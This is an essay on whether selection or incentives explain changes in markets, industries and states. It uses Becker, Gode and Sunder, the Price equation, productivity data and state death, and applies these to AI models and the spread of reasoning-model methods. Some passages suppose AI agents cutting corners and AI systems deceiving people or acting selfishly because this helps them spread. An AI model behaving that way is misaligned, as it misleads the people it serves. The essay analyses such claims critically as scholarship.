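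Alchian's article supports only the weaker conclusion that surviving firms have made some profit. He pointed out that the market selects among the actions that firms have tried. If no one has thought of the best way to wash sheets, competition among laundries will not make it common.

Sidney Winter worked out what else Friedman's argument requires, beginning with *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). One requirement is that firms keep making decisions in the same way. A manager who tosses a coin every morning may hit on the most profitable action today, and the profit may make his firm bigger, but he will toss the coin again tomorrow. Friedman's argument can therefore work for firms that act out of habit, but not for firms that act purely by chance.

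Profitable firms must also grow. Suppose that one method earns 10 percent a year on capital and another earns 6 percent, and that each starts with half of the industry's capital. If all the firms reinvest everything, the better method's share will rise to about 68 percent in twenty years. If the owners using the better method instead spend half their profits on themselves, their capital will grow at only 5 percent a year and their share will fall to about 45 percent, even though their method remains more profitable.

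This slow selection works only if the same method stays better throughout, and twenty years is a long time in most industries. Competition also has to be strong, since the only laundry on an island can waste soap for decades and stay in business.

The imaginary firms mentioned earlier, which keep the first AI agent they install and put a copy in every new branch, meet these conditions. The copies make the agent's behavior persist, and the branches link profit to growth, so corner-cutting can spread without anyone choosing it. Both facts would need checking in a real industry, where a firm that replaces its agent every six months may be more like the manager with the coin.

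### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) went further than Alchian by modeling an orderly market in which nobody optimizes and nobody goes out of business. People buy less of a good when its price rises, which economists call the law of demand. Textbooks derive this by assuming that consumers choose the combination of goods they like best. Becker instead assumed "impulsive" consumers, who choose at random among the combinations that use up their budget.

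Suppose that each consumer has 100 to spend on bread and cheese, and that a unit of either costs 1. One buys 90 units of bread and 10 of cheese, another buys 5 and 95, and over a large crowd the average is 50 of each. Then the price of bread doubles. A consumer who spends everything on bread now gets only 50 units, so the average falls to 25. Average purchases of cheese stay at 50. Peck (2006) gives the general formula:

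average quantity = average share of the budget × budget ÷ price

After the price rise, consumers buy an average of 0.5 × 100 ÷ 2 = 25 units of bread. The shares don't have to be spread evenly. If consumers spent 30 percent of their money on bread on average, they would buy an average of 30 units before the price rise and 15 after it. But the average share must stay the same when the price changes.

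Bread purchases fall partly because the higher price makes everyone poorer. Becker removed this effect by compensating the consumers. After the price rise, 50 units of each good cost 150, so suppose each consumer now has 150. They still choose at random, and on average they buy 37.5 units of bread and 75 of cheese. Bread purchases still fall, even though the consumers could afford the old average.

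*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) explains that Becker derived the same direction of change from inert consumers, who want to keep buying what they bought before. With 150 to spend, a consumer who used to buy 20 units of bread and 80 of cheese needs only 120 and can carry on. One who used to buy 80 units of bread and 20 of cheese needs 180 and has to cut back.

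Becker's budget resembles a filter that removes combinations of goods rather than people. After the uncompensated price rise, nobody can buy 60 units of bread, even if they want to. Someone using either the incentive version or the Darwinian version of an argument would not look for this cause, because it doesn't require anyone to respond to the price or to fail.

Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions that a market can obey the law of demand and still be inefficient. For example, a shopper who chooses at random buys 50 units of cheese on average, even if they hate cheese. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use Becker's result to criticize textbook economics. Friedman had said that economists should judge an assumption by its predictions. If assuming random shoppers predicts the slope of demand as well as assuming rational ones,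 his test gives no reason to insist on rationality. Without that assumption, economists cannot claim that markets make the best use of what people have.

In the same year, Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's argument shows how consumers respond to prices but not where those prices come from. Somebody had to raise the price of bread, perhaps a baker who saw his shelves empty by noon. An article at Econlib adds that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly change what people can choose. For example, neighbors who frown at bad parking don't remove any spaces, so a driver who parks at random will go on as before. Only a driver who minds the frowns will change, and to predict that we need to know what drivers want.

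### Random traders in an auction

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder seemed to have answered Kirzner in 1993, when they published simulations in which random bids produced the prices as well as the trades. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the work began in a course on program trading he was teaching at Carnegie Mellon University. His students had written programs to trade against one another, and they asked him to enter one of his own. He and Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code.

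Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the published experiment. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, dealt in a nameless commodity. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to him, and each seller what it would cost her to supply one. They traded in a continuous double auction, in which anyone may call out a bid or an offer at any moment and a trade takes place as soon as the two meet. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different supply and demand, and compared three kinds of trader:

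- Graduate students of business, who traded as they saw fit.
- Unconstrained "zero-intelligence" programs, which named any price from 1 to 200 at random.
- Constrained zero-intelligence programs, which also chose at random but never named a price at which they would lose money.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. The students and the constrained programs both came close to 99 percent, while the unconstrained programs reached roughly 90 percent or less. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found plenty of bugs, but none that changed the result.

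A market with four traders shows how random bidding can do so well. One buyer values a unit at 100 and the other at 60. One seller's cost is 40 and the other's is 80. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, which creates a gain of 60. Unconstrained programs may then make a second trade between the other two, which the no-loss rule forbids. That trade destroys 20, because a unit that cost 80 goes to a buyer who values it at 60.

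The rule still allows the buyers and sellers to pair off the wrong way around, in which case two trades create gains of 20 each, or 40 in all. But the auction makes this less likely by favoring the higher bid. If each buyer makes one random bid between zero and his own value, the buyer who values the unit at 100 will outbid the other 70 percent of the time.

Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that it is neither. A market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but it cannot stop a buyer with 100 from paying 100 for something worth 60 to her, because the organizers don't know what it is worth to her and have no reason to care. Refusing such a trade is her own rational decision. Sunder, however, considers the no-loss condition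 so weak that it is hard to distinguish from the constraints markets do impose.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about where the rule comes from, so the gap between the two kinds of program measures what traders contribute by avoiding losses. But avoiding losses falls far short of maximizing profit. A constrained seller with a cost of 34 is as likely to ask for 35 as for 190.

Bankruptcy would not have supplied the missing rule, because the unconstrained programs all bid in the same way. Those that went broke would have differed from the survivors mainly in their luck and the values or costs they had received. The survivors would have kept naming prices at random, as Winter's argument about persistence implies.

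The evidence is weaker for the claim that prices settle where supply equals demand. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for constrained programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past bids and offers to estimate which prices others would accept, so even simple learning greatly reduces the scatter. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can also differ from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer had relied on Gode and Sunder's prices to reject Kirzner's objection, but stable prices seem to require traders who learn, which is close to what Kirzner said.

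*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still adopts the stronger reading of Gode and Sunder, that market structure mostly determines market outcomes. It argues that rules matter even more when the traders are software whose aims people may not be able to see. This argument holds for software that refuses losing trades, but the rules of an auction do not guarantee that software will refuse them.

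### What a filter explanation needs

Nozick distinguishes filters from equilibrium processes, and both can produce the same change in an industry's averages. If the hand laundries close, a filter has lowered the average use of labor. The average can fall by the same amount through an equilibrium process, in which owners expect the wage rise and buy machines, and each purchase puts more pressure on the owners who have not yet bought one. To tell which happened, an economist would have to follow individual laundries and see whether they changed their methods or closed.

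In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster insisted on evidence of this sort. He criticized social scientists who explain a practice by pointing to someone who benefits from it. Hostility between two groups of workers may help employers keep wages down, but that does not explain the hostility. An explanation by effects must show how the benefit causes the practice to continue, even though the people concerned neither intended the benefit nor recognized that the practice produced it.

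The laundries contain such a loop. Machines save labor, the saving keeps a laundry open, and an open laundry goes on using its machines. Friedman proposed a loop like this for firms in general, and Winter stated the conditions under which it works. Someone who says that AI systems deceive people because deception helps them spread needs the same kind of evidence, showing that people copied or kept the deceptive systems more often and did so because of what the deception achieved.

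Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that rational-choice explanations work best where the environment leaves people little room to act otherwise. The theory does better with firms than with consumers, and better with parties competing for votes than with voters. A shopper can go on buying things for poor reasons, but a firm in a crowded market cannot ignore its costs for long. When economists correctly predict what such a firm will do, they succeed largely because of the pressures on it, and they may have learned very little about its managers.

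In a crowded market, "firms want profit" will often predict as well as "unprofitable firms disappear", so restating the argument in terms of incentives will seem to lose nothing. The predictions differ when owners misjudge what is profitable or care about something else. If the owners of the hand laundries are proud of their craft and would sooner close than buy a machine, an account of their wishes and beliefs correctly predicts that none of them will change, but is not enough to predict that hand washing will disappear from the town. That prediction also requires that the owners keep to their methods, that losses close laundries, and that the closures come before the wage falls again.

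The filter doesn't explain why any particular owner bought machines. That question is about the owner herself, and Penrose's kind of answer is the right one. But a town council that wanted to save hand washing would waste its time telling the proud owners how valuable their craft is, because they already believe that and each still needs another 2 a day to break even.

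## Productivity growth and the Price equation

Someone who followed every laundry in the town could work out how much of the fall in average labor use came from hand laundries closing and how much from owners buying machines. The Price equation is a general method for dividing a change in any average this way. George Price published it in the early 1970s, after he took up evolutionary theory. Economists use similar calculations to study productivity, and Hendrycks appeals to the equation when he applies Darwinism to AI.

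### The equation and its derivation

The change in a trait's average equals the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, plus the average change within lineages, where lineages that spread more count for more. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes this as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *z* is a member's trait value, such as the hours of labor a laundry uses, and z̄ is the population average.
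- *q* is a member's share of the population at the start, and *q′* is the share that its successors make up at the end.
- *w* is relative fitness, *q′* ÷ *q*. It is above 1 for members whose share grows, and its average is always 1.
- Δ*z* is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its successors, and Δz̄ is the change in the population average.
- E is an average that uses the starting shares *q* as weights.
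- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive when members with more of the trait tend to spread more.

The derivation takes four lines, in which Σ means adding up over all members:

Δz̄ = Σ q′(z + Δz) − Σ qz

= Σ qw(z + Δz) − Σ qz

= (Σ qwz − Σ qz) + Σ qwΔz

= Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The second line replaces *q′* with *qw*, which is how we defined *w*. The last line follows because *w* averages 1, so Σ *qz* equals the average of *w* times the average of *z*.

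Suppose again that half the laundries use six hours of labor and half use three. If the hand laundries all close, their relative fitness is 0 and the machine laundries' is 2. The covariance is then 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and nothing has changed within any laundry. If their owners buy machines instead, every laundry has a relative fitness of 1 and the covariance is zero. Half the laundries have cut their labor by three hours, which also lowers the average by 1.5 hours.

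Gardner stresses that the equation comes from rearranging definitions, not from a law about how populations behave. It is an identity, so it holds for every population, much as a household's savings always equal its income minus its spending. It therefore can't show what caused a change. The calculation would be the same whether the hand laundries closed because wages rose or because a flood ruined their stock.

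### Two AI models and a falling average

In a hypothetical market, two AI models are each scored from 0 to 1 on how strictly they keep to their rules. Model A starts with 60 percent of all use and model B with 40 percent. A's use then stays level while B's grows by half, so their shares become equal. Meanwhile, A's developer loosens A's rules.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use at the start | 60% | 40% | |
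| Share of use at the end | 50% | 50% | |
| Relative fitness | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Constraint score at the start | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Constraint score at the end | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

If A had kept its rules, the average score would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.55, because B now gets more of the use. This fall of 0.05 is the covariance. Loosening A's rules lowered the average by another 0.10, because A's score dropped by 0.2 and A has half of the use. So one third of the total fall came from users' growing preference for B, and two thirds came from one developer's decision to loosen A's rules.

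Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. In this market, both terms reflect people's choices, because users chose B and A's developer chose to loosen A. An analyst who sees B's growth as natural selection and one who sees it as customers getting what they want would fill in the same table and get the same result, so the equation can't be used to decide which of them is right.

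The biological names can mislead. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, describes everything outside the covariance as "stochastic forces". The developer's decision to loosen A falls outside the covariance, but it was not random.

### Dividing the same fall differently

The shares of one third and two thirds depend on a convention. The Price equation weights the change in A's rules by A's share of use at the end, which is 50 percent. Frank's (2012) review, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives another version that uses the share at the start. The total fall is still 0.15, but A's loosening then accounts for 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of it and the shift in use for only 0.03, or one fifth.

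Frank sees uses for both versions. In his example, some animals in a population are too sick to breed but would have had very unusual offspring. The version with starting shares counts these imaginary offspring, while Price's original version leaves them out. Similarly, an AI developer might remove every rule from a model just as its last customers leave. Price's version would give this decision no weight, which is sensible for measuring what people are using now.

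The division between selection and transmission also depends on what one counts as a member of the population. Suppose a hundred firms use AI equally, 60 of them with A and 40 with B, and ten firms switch from A to B, the looser model. If the members are models, B's share has grown and A's has shrunk, and the average score falls by 0.05 through the selection term. If the members are firms, none has grown or shrunk, but ten have each lowered their score by 0.5 by changing software, so the same 0.05 fall appears in the transmission term.

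### American factories and shops

Economists face the same bookkeeping problem when an industry becomes more productive. Managers may have improved the factories they run, or customers may have moved to factories that were already better. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan separated these possibilities with census records that follow individual American establishments, meaning single factories or shops. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), they split the growth of an industry's productivity into five parts:

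- Improvement within surviving establishments, at their old shares of output.
- Shifts of output toward establishments that were already more productive.
- A cross term, which is positive when the establishments that improve are also the ones that grow.
- The arrival of new establishments that are more productive than the old average.
- The closure of establishments that were less productive than the average.

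For American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, improvement within surviving factories accounted for roughly half of the growth in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labor, capital and materials together. The cross term accounted for about a third, and entry and exit together for about a quarter. Shifts toward factories that were already more productive made a slightly negative contribution.

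The choice of convention matters because it determines how the cross term is counted. In the example of the two AI models, the cross term is small, at +0.02, because the model that loosened its rules was losing share. In manufacturing it is a third of the total. Price's convention would add it to the improvement within factories, while Frank's alternative would add it to the shifts between them. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan also tried a method that in effect divides it equally between the two, which raised the share from improvement within factories to about two thirds. Economists who say that most productivity growth happens inside factories should therefore say which method they used.

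In retailing, by contrast, the same economists later found that almost all the growth in labor productivity from 1987 to 1997 came from new shops that were much more productive than the ones that closed. Much of this growth involved national chains opening stores while less productive independent shops disappeared. Surviving shops contributed little, so it would be wrong to restate the finding as "shopkeepers wanted higher productivity and so improved their shops."

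A better restatement would include the chains' executives, who expected to profit from new stores and decided where to put them. It would also include the shop closures, which the executives may have caused without intending to. The census records show that the shops closed but not why. Some owners may have lost their customers to a chain, while others may have retired with nobody to take over.

New shops also expose a gap in Price's original equation, which assigns every member at the end to a predecessor at the start. Closures are easy to include, because a shop that closes simply has a fitness of zero. But an entirely new shop has no predecessor. Frank describes an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that adds a term for newcomers. If newcomers make up a fraction *p* of the population and have an average trait of z*, then:

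Δz̄ = (1 − p) × [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] + p × (z* − z̄)

Suppose a model C with a constraint score of 0.1 takes a fifth of all use, and A and B share the rest equally. The older models contribute 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.12 to the change in the average, and C contributes 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.10, so the average falls from 0.60 to 0.38. But if A's developer made C, one could also treat C as A's successor, and the newcomer term would disappear. The same choice arises in the retail figures, because a chain's new store is a newcomer among shops but part of the growth of an old firm.

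### What Hendrycks can get from the equation

The Price equation contains no biology, and Hendrycks makes the stronger claim that it formally justifies each of the three conditions for natural selection (variation, retention and differential fitness).

The equation shows why the conditions matter. If A and B had the same constraint score, or if both grew at the same rate, the covariance would be zero. The need for retention is less obvious, because the derivation never assumed that successors resemble their predecessors, but without that resemblance selection has no lasting effect on the average. Suppose that A and B gain and lose share as before, but each new version's score is unrelated to the old one, and both come out at 0.6. The shift toward B still contributes −0.05, but A's fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and B's rise from 0.3 to 0.6 together contribute +0.05, so the average stays at 0.6.

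Hendrycks requires only a slight resemblance between old and new versions for the condition to hold, but a slight resemblance produces only a small effect. If new versions kept only a tenth of the old models' differences from the average, A would be 0.62 and B 0.57, and the average would fall by 0.005 instead of 0.05. Godfrey-Smith cautions more generally that the usual verbal summaries of natural selection have counterexamples and don't correspond in any simple way to the formal models.

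The Price equation's wide applicability is also weak evidence that AI is a Darwinian case, because the equation applies to much more than Darwinian evolution. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs. The trait is how unpredictable a singer's song is, and a singer's fitness depends on how many later singers he influences. Average unpredictability can change because singers with unpredictable songs influence more singers, or because learners change the songs they pick up.

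In Frank (2026), *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, the same algebra covers comparisons between groups where neither descends from the other. A demographer comparing death rates in two towns can separate the effect of one town having more old people from the effect of people dying at different rates at the same age. Economists similarly divide the wage gap between two groups into a part that reflects differences in education and a part that reflects differences in pay for the same education, which may be due to discrimination.

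So Hendrycks can use the equation to answer someone who thinks selection requires genes, but not to show that selfish AI will spread. That depends on the sign of the covariance, which is positive if selfish systems gain share and negative if they lose it, and the equation holds in both cases. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) also derives the equation, but its predictions come from further assumptions about how AI systems reproduce.

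### The football joke

In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues compared the Price equation to the Dutch footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Both are always true, and in their view neither tells us anything we did not already know.

Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to be told that the aim is to score more goals, because she can't make sense of the play otherwise. He argues that the equation similarly defines selection for every case, which no model of a particular population could do. He agrees that predictions require such a model. His reply is a good defense of the equation as a definition, but it gives little help to anyone who uses it to forecast.

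Frank himself called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, and he complains that the critics present his own point as a discovery. He says the equation solves no problem that other methods can't, but that, like good notation, it can make hidden connections visible. He also accepts that one round of figures is not enough to calculate the next. The table for A and B shows that the average is now 0.45, but not whether B will keep growing or A's developer will loosen A again.

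According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate the pressure of selection from the properties of the population. For example, a covariance of −0.05 could mean that users strongly prefer looser models but the available models are similar, or that users weakly prefer them but the models differ greatly.

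One can try to separate the two by fitting a straight line to the data. The covariance equals the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. For A and B the slope is about −0.83 and the variance is 0.06. The line predicts that a model whose score is lower by 0.1 has a relative fitness about 0.08 higher, but the slope may not be the effect of constraints on popularity.

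van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, explains when this reading fails. The line gives the effect of a trait only if the trait really affects fitness in a straight line, and if there are enough data to estimate it. He shows that one can write a different version of the equation for each statistical model, with a curve in place of the line, for instance. Every version is an identity, so the fact that the two sides match can't tell us which one describes the real process. Ordinary statistical tests have to do that.

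Suppose three equally used models have constraint scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Buyers find the loosest one reckless and the strictest one tiresome, so the models' relative fitness is 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8. The covariance between score and fitness is zero, so the regression line is flat. Gardner is right that the line gives the correct effect of selection on the average score, which stays at 0.5. But buyers do care about constraints, even though the slope is zero. If the strictest model left the market and the other two started again with equal shares, the same preferences would raise the average from 0.35 to about 0.39, while a flat line would predict no change.

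The problem remains even with records of the whole population. Van Veelen imagines a genetic disorder so rare that a country has only a handful of patients. A doctor may know what happened to every one of them and still be unable to tell a new patient her chances. Similarly, if a market has only two AI models, knowing every user's choice gives us only two points, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. If B is also cheaper than A, we can't tell from the figures whether users wanted looser rules or a lower price.

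### Where to look for causes

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, take a position between the critics and the enthusiasts. They call the equation a statistical identity, but think its parts can stand for causes given assumptions about what affects what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that their treatment sets aside hidden common causes for the sake of simplicity. In AI, a shortage of money could be such a cause. It might lead a developer to cut both its prices and its safety checks, and its model would then become looser and more popular at the same time, even if no customer cared about the checks.

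In a later article, Frank places the causal assumption in the choice of what to hold fixed. When we said that A's developer was responsible for two thirds of the fall, we compared the actual market with one in which A kept its rules and everything else stayed the same. That comparison gives the effect of the developer's decision only if the decision did not change how many people used A.

Suppose a regulator had forbidden A's developer to loosen the rules. If users chose between A and B on price alone, the shares would still have become equal and the average would have stopped at 0.55, so the ban would have prevented two thirds of the fall. But perhaps the developer loosened A because customers were about to leave over its refusals. If the ban had made them leave and A's share had dropped to 30 percent, the average would have been 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, the same as without the ban.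 The whole fall would then appear in the selection term, although the same demand for looser AI caused it.

The table is the same in both cases, but the regulator can use it to decide whom to ask. Since most of the measured fall came from the change to A, she should start with A's developer and find out what its customers were saying before it changed the rules. In retailing, where surviving shops contributed little to productivity growth, she would have learned much less from interviewing their managers than from listing which shops had opened and closed and visiting the former owners of the closed ones.

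## States that were eliminated and states that copied their rivals

Countries disappear far less often than shops close. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American theorist Kenneth Waltz bet that states, perhaps even Uganda, would outlast companies such as Ford and IBM over the next hundred years. He still argued that competition makes states alike, much as market competition makes firms alike.

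Waltz reasoned that no government stands above states to protect them, so each must look after itself. Some do this better than others, through skill or luck, and the rest either copy them or fail. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the main continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, the corps of officers who plan wars in peacetime. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz put down to their distance from the competition.

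He described a second process, socialization, in which states that deal with one another come to follow the same conventions. When the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, Trotsky expected to issue revolutionary proclamations and then shut the foreign ministry. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending conferences and signing treaties like other countries' diplomats.

Political scientists usually call the competitive process selection, but it combines elimination with emulation, which require different evidence. In elimination, the states that die are mainly those with the losing practice, and the survivors carry on as before. This can happen without anyone understanding it. In emulation, a government observes a rival, forms a belief about why the rival did well, and decides to do the same. No state has to die, although fear of dying may motivate the government. A low death rate among states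 therefore doesn't refute Waltz, but it limits how much of their similarity elimination can explain.

### How often states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She reports in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. For example, Paraguay lost a war to Argentina and Brazil in 1870, and Japan annexed Korea early in the twentieth century.

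One death every three years is enough to frighten a foreign minister, but it changes the mix of states slowly. The world had about a third as many states then as it has now, or roughly 65, so a state had about a 1 in 200 chance of dying in any given year. Suppose that half the states had good armies and half had bad ones, that no government ever changed its army, and that only states with bad armies died. The bad half would then shrink by about 1 percent a year. After fifty years, the share of states with good armies would have risen from 50 percent to only 62 percent. A government that hires foreign instructors can change its army much faster than that.

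How well a state was organized did not reliably determine whether it survived. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found that power was only weakly related to survival, while states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would take the country in between, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland disappeared in the 1790s, but not because it lacked some practice it could have learned from its neighbors. When location determines which states die, the survivors may govern and fight in different ways.

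The number of state deaths depends on what counts as a state. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* adds 100 states that earlier lists had left out. It counts 134 states in 1816, and accession, conquest and unification then reduced the number to a low in 1912. A later version, *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), raises the total for the whole period from 363 to 482. If the missing states were small and short-lived, elimination was stronger in the nineteenth century than Fazal's figures suggest. But when rulers agreed to join a larger state, their state disappeared through their choice rather than through blind selection.

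After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the victors of the Second World War wrote into the United Nations Charter. She also credits nuclear weapons and the growth of trade, which gave countries access to one another's resources without fighting. But the political scientist Lemke also followed groups that held territory without being recognized as states, and their death rate appears to have fallen by more than that of sovereign states, according to a notice of his book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

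The decline in conquest let badly run states survive. Fazal cites Mobutu, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to guard the country's borders. Like a business without competitors, he was under little pressure to perform well. Such rulers may not stay this secure, since Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes the norm against conquest as crumbling. Even when conquest was more common, many conquered states recovered. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of which ones did.

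### Why the Hanseatic League lost to kings

Whole kinds of state disappeared from Europe between about 1300 and 1650, so that period is a better place to look for elimination. In *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, Spruyt (1994) asks why sovereign territorial states, in which a central authority rules within fixed borders, displaced city-states and leagues of cities.

Spruyt disputes the usual explanation that sovereign states won wars because they were bigger, arguing that city-states were often richer and sometimes had more soldiers. Around 1450, Venice and its mainland territories had 60 percent more revenue than France. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army a century and a half later numbered about 14,000. In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic was a leading power with about as many people as Venice.

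Spruyt looks instead at what each kind of government could make its own members do. The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, joined between 160 and 200 trading towns in northern Europe, but no town could make the others adopt common weights, coins or laws. French kings, by contrast, cut the number of mints from about 300 to about 30 by the early fourteenth century. The Hansa negotiated treaties as a whole but let each town decide whether to ratify them. A town that broke an agreement kept what it gained and shared the blame with all the other towns. When English negotiators in the sixteenth century asked for a list of members, the league refused because it feared that England would bargain with the towns one by one.

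At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognize the Hanseatic League but admitted three of its towns, Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck, as city-states. Strength alone cannot explain this choice, since the league included those towns. The princes wanted partners with known borders and representatives who could keep a promise.

Spruyt does allow for a "Darwinian" process, in which territorial states mobilized their economies better and gradually encroached on the Hansa's towns. Meanwhile, German princes copied the administration and laws of territorial states, and towns left the league for a prince's protection or declared themselves independent. No single defeat ended the Hansa, and Lübeck was still trading when it died. The city-states lasted longer, until Napoleon absorbed them. By then some of their leaders had recognized that internal divisions were damaging them and had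 tried, mostly without success, to copy the great territorial monarchies.

A restatement in terms of incentives covers most of this history. Merchants wanted predictable courts and coins, kings wanted revenue, and negotiators wanted agreements that would hold. The restatement also has to include how each choice changed the next one, because membership in a league became less attractive as more of its neighbors became sovereign states that preferred to deal with other sovereign states. Nobody chose the resulting Europe of sovereign states, although people chose nearly every step toward it. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt argues that this outcome was not inevitable either.

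### German instructors in Chile

João Resende-Santos studied emulation among states that felt threatened but were seldom eliminated. His *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) describes how Argentina, Brazil and Chile rebuilt their armies on European models between about 1870 and 1930.

Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific when it hired the German officer Emil Körner in 1885 to help remake its army. Elimination leaves winners as they are, so it can't explain this decision. Fear of its neighbors can, because Chile expected Peru to want its land back and also had a border dispute with Argentina. Argentina watched Chile rearm, brought in German instructors of its own and introduced conscription in 1901. Brazil was in less danger and moved more slowly. It brought in a French military mission in 1919, after France had been on the winning side in the First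 World War. Resende-Santos concludes that these states copied armies that had succeeded in war, and that the level of threat determined when and how thoroughly they did so.

Jason Sharman doubts that either elimination or learning usually works so well. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), a history of European expansion, he argues that elimination requires states to die often and differences in military effectiveness to be large and lasting, and that these conditions rarely held. Learning is difficult because big wars are rare, every victory has many possible causes, and a method that wins one war may be useless in the next. Between 1500 and 1800, in his account, Europeans in Asia and Africa usually fought in small numbers beside local allies and deferred to the strongest Asian empires, so the massed infantry of European battlefields explains little of what they gained. He thinks rulers often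 copied foreign armies to look modern and legitimate.

The South American armies give some support to both writers. As Resende-Santos says, their governments watched Europe and one another. Copying made the armies more alike, but it didn't show that the copied methods were better. Argentina and Chile came close to war around 1900 but settled their dispute in 1902, so neither learned whether its German training would have won.

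### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

AI developers can check a copied method much more easily than a general can, because they can train a model and score it on problems with known answers. Sharman's objection to learning is therefore weaker for the abilities that such tests measure, but it is just as strong for safety practices, whose benefits are largely accidents that don't happen.

Developers have also rarely been eliminated. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all building large language models in early 2023, and all of them still are. Among the better-known companies, Inflection AI has come closest to elimination. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, who carried on there, much as towns carried on after leaving the Hansa. What remained of Inflection turned to serving businesses.

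Methods, meanwhile, spread within months. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. On a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on its first attempt, against 12 percent for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's ordinary model. OpenAI hid the intermediate steps from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, so rivals could see that the approach worked but not exactly how.

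DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November. Alibaba followed later that month and Google in December. On January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, along with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and a paper explaining the method. The paper begins with an experimental version called R1-Zero:

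1. The developers took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers.
2. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem.
3. A simple program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format.
4. Training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that had scored above the group's average.

R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its answers grew longer without anyone instructing it to think longer. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8 percent, about the same as o1 at the time. By the end of March, xAI, Anthropic and Google had released models that could reason at length, and France's Mistral followed in June.

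Some of this may have been parallel invention. In early 2024, months before o1, DeepSeek had published the learning technique it later used in R1, and the other companies were doing their own research. But OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, though it acknowledged that text from the web could have included some. o1 certainly gave everyone evidence that the approach was worth paying for. Suppose a training program costs 10 and earns 30 if it works. At a 20 percent chance of success, it returns 6 on average, so a sensible company declines. Once a rival has succeeded and the chance looks more like 80 percent, the average return is 24.

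DeepSeek influenced OpenAI in turn. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning, and in February 2025 OpenAI began showing o3-mini users a fuller version of that model's reasoning.

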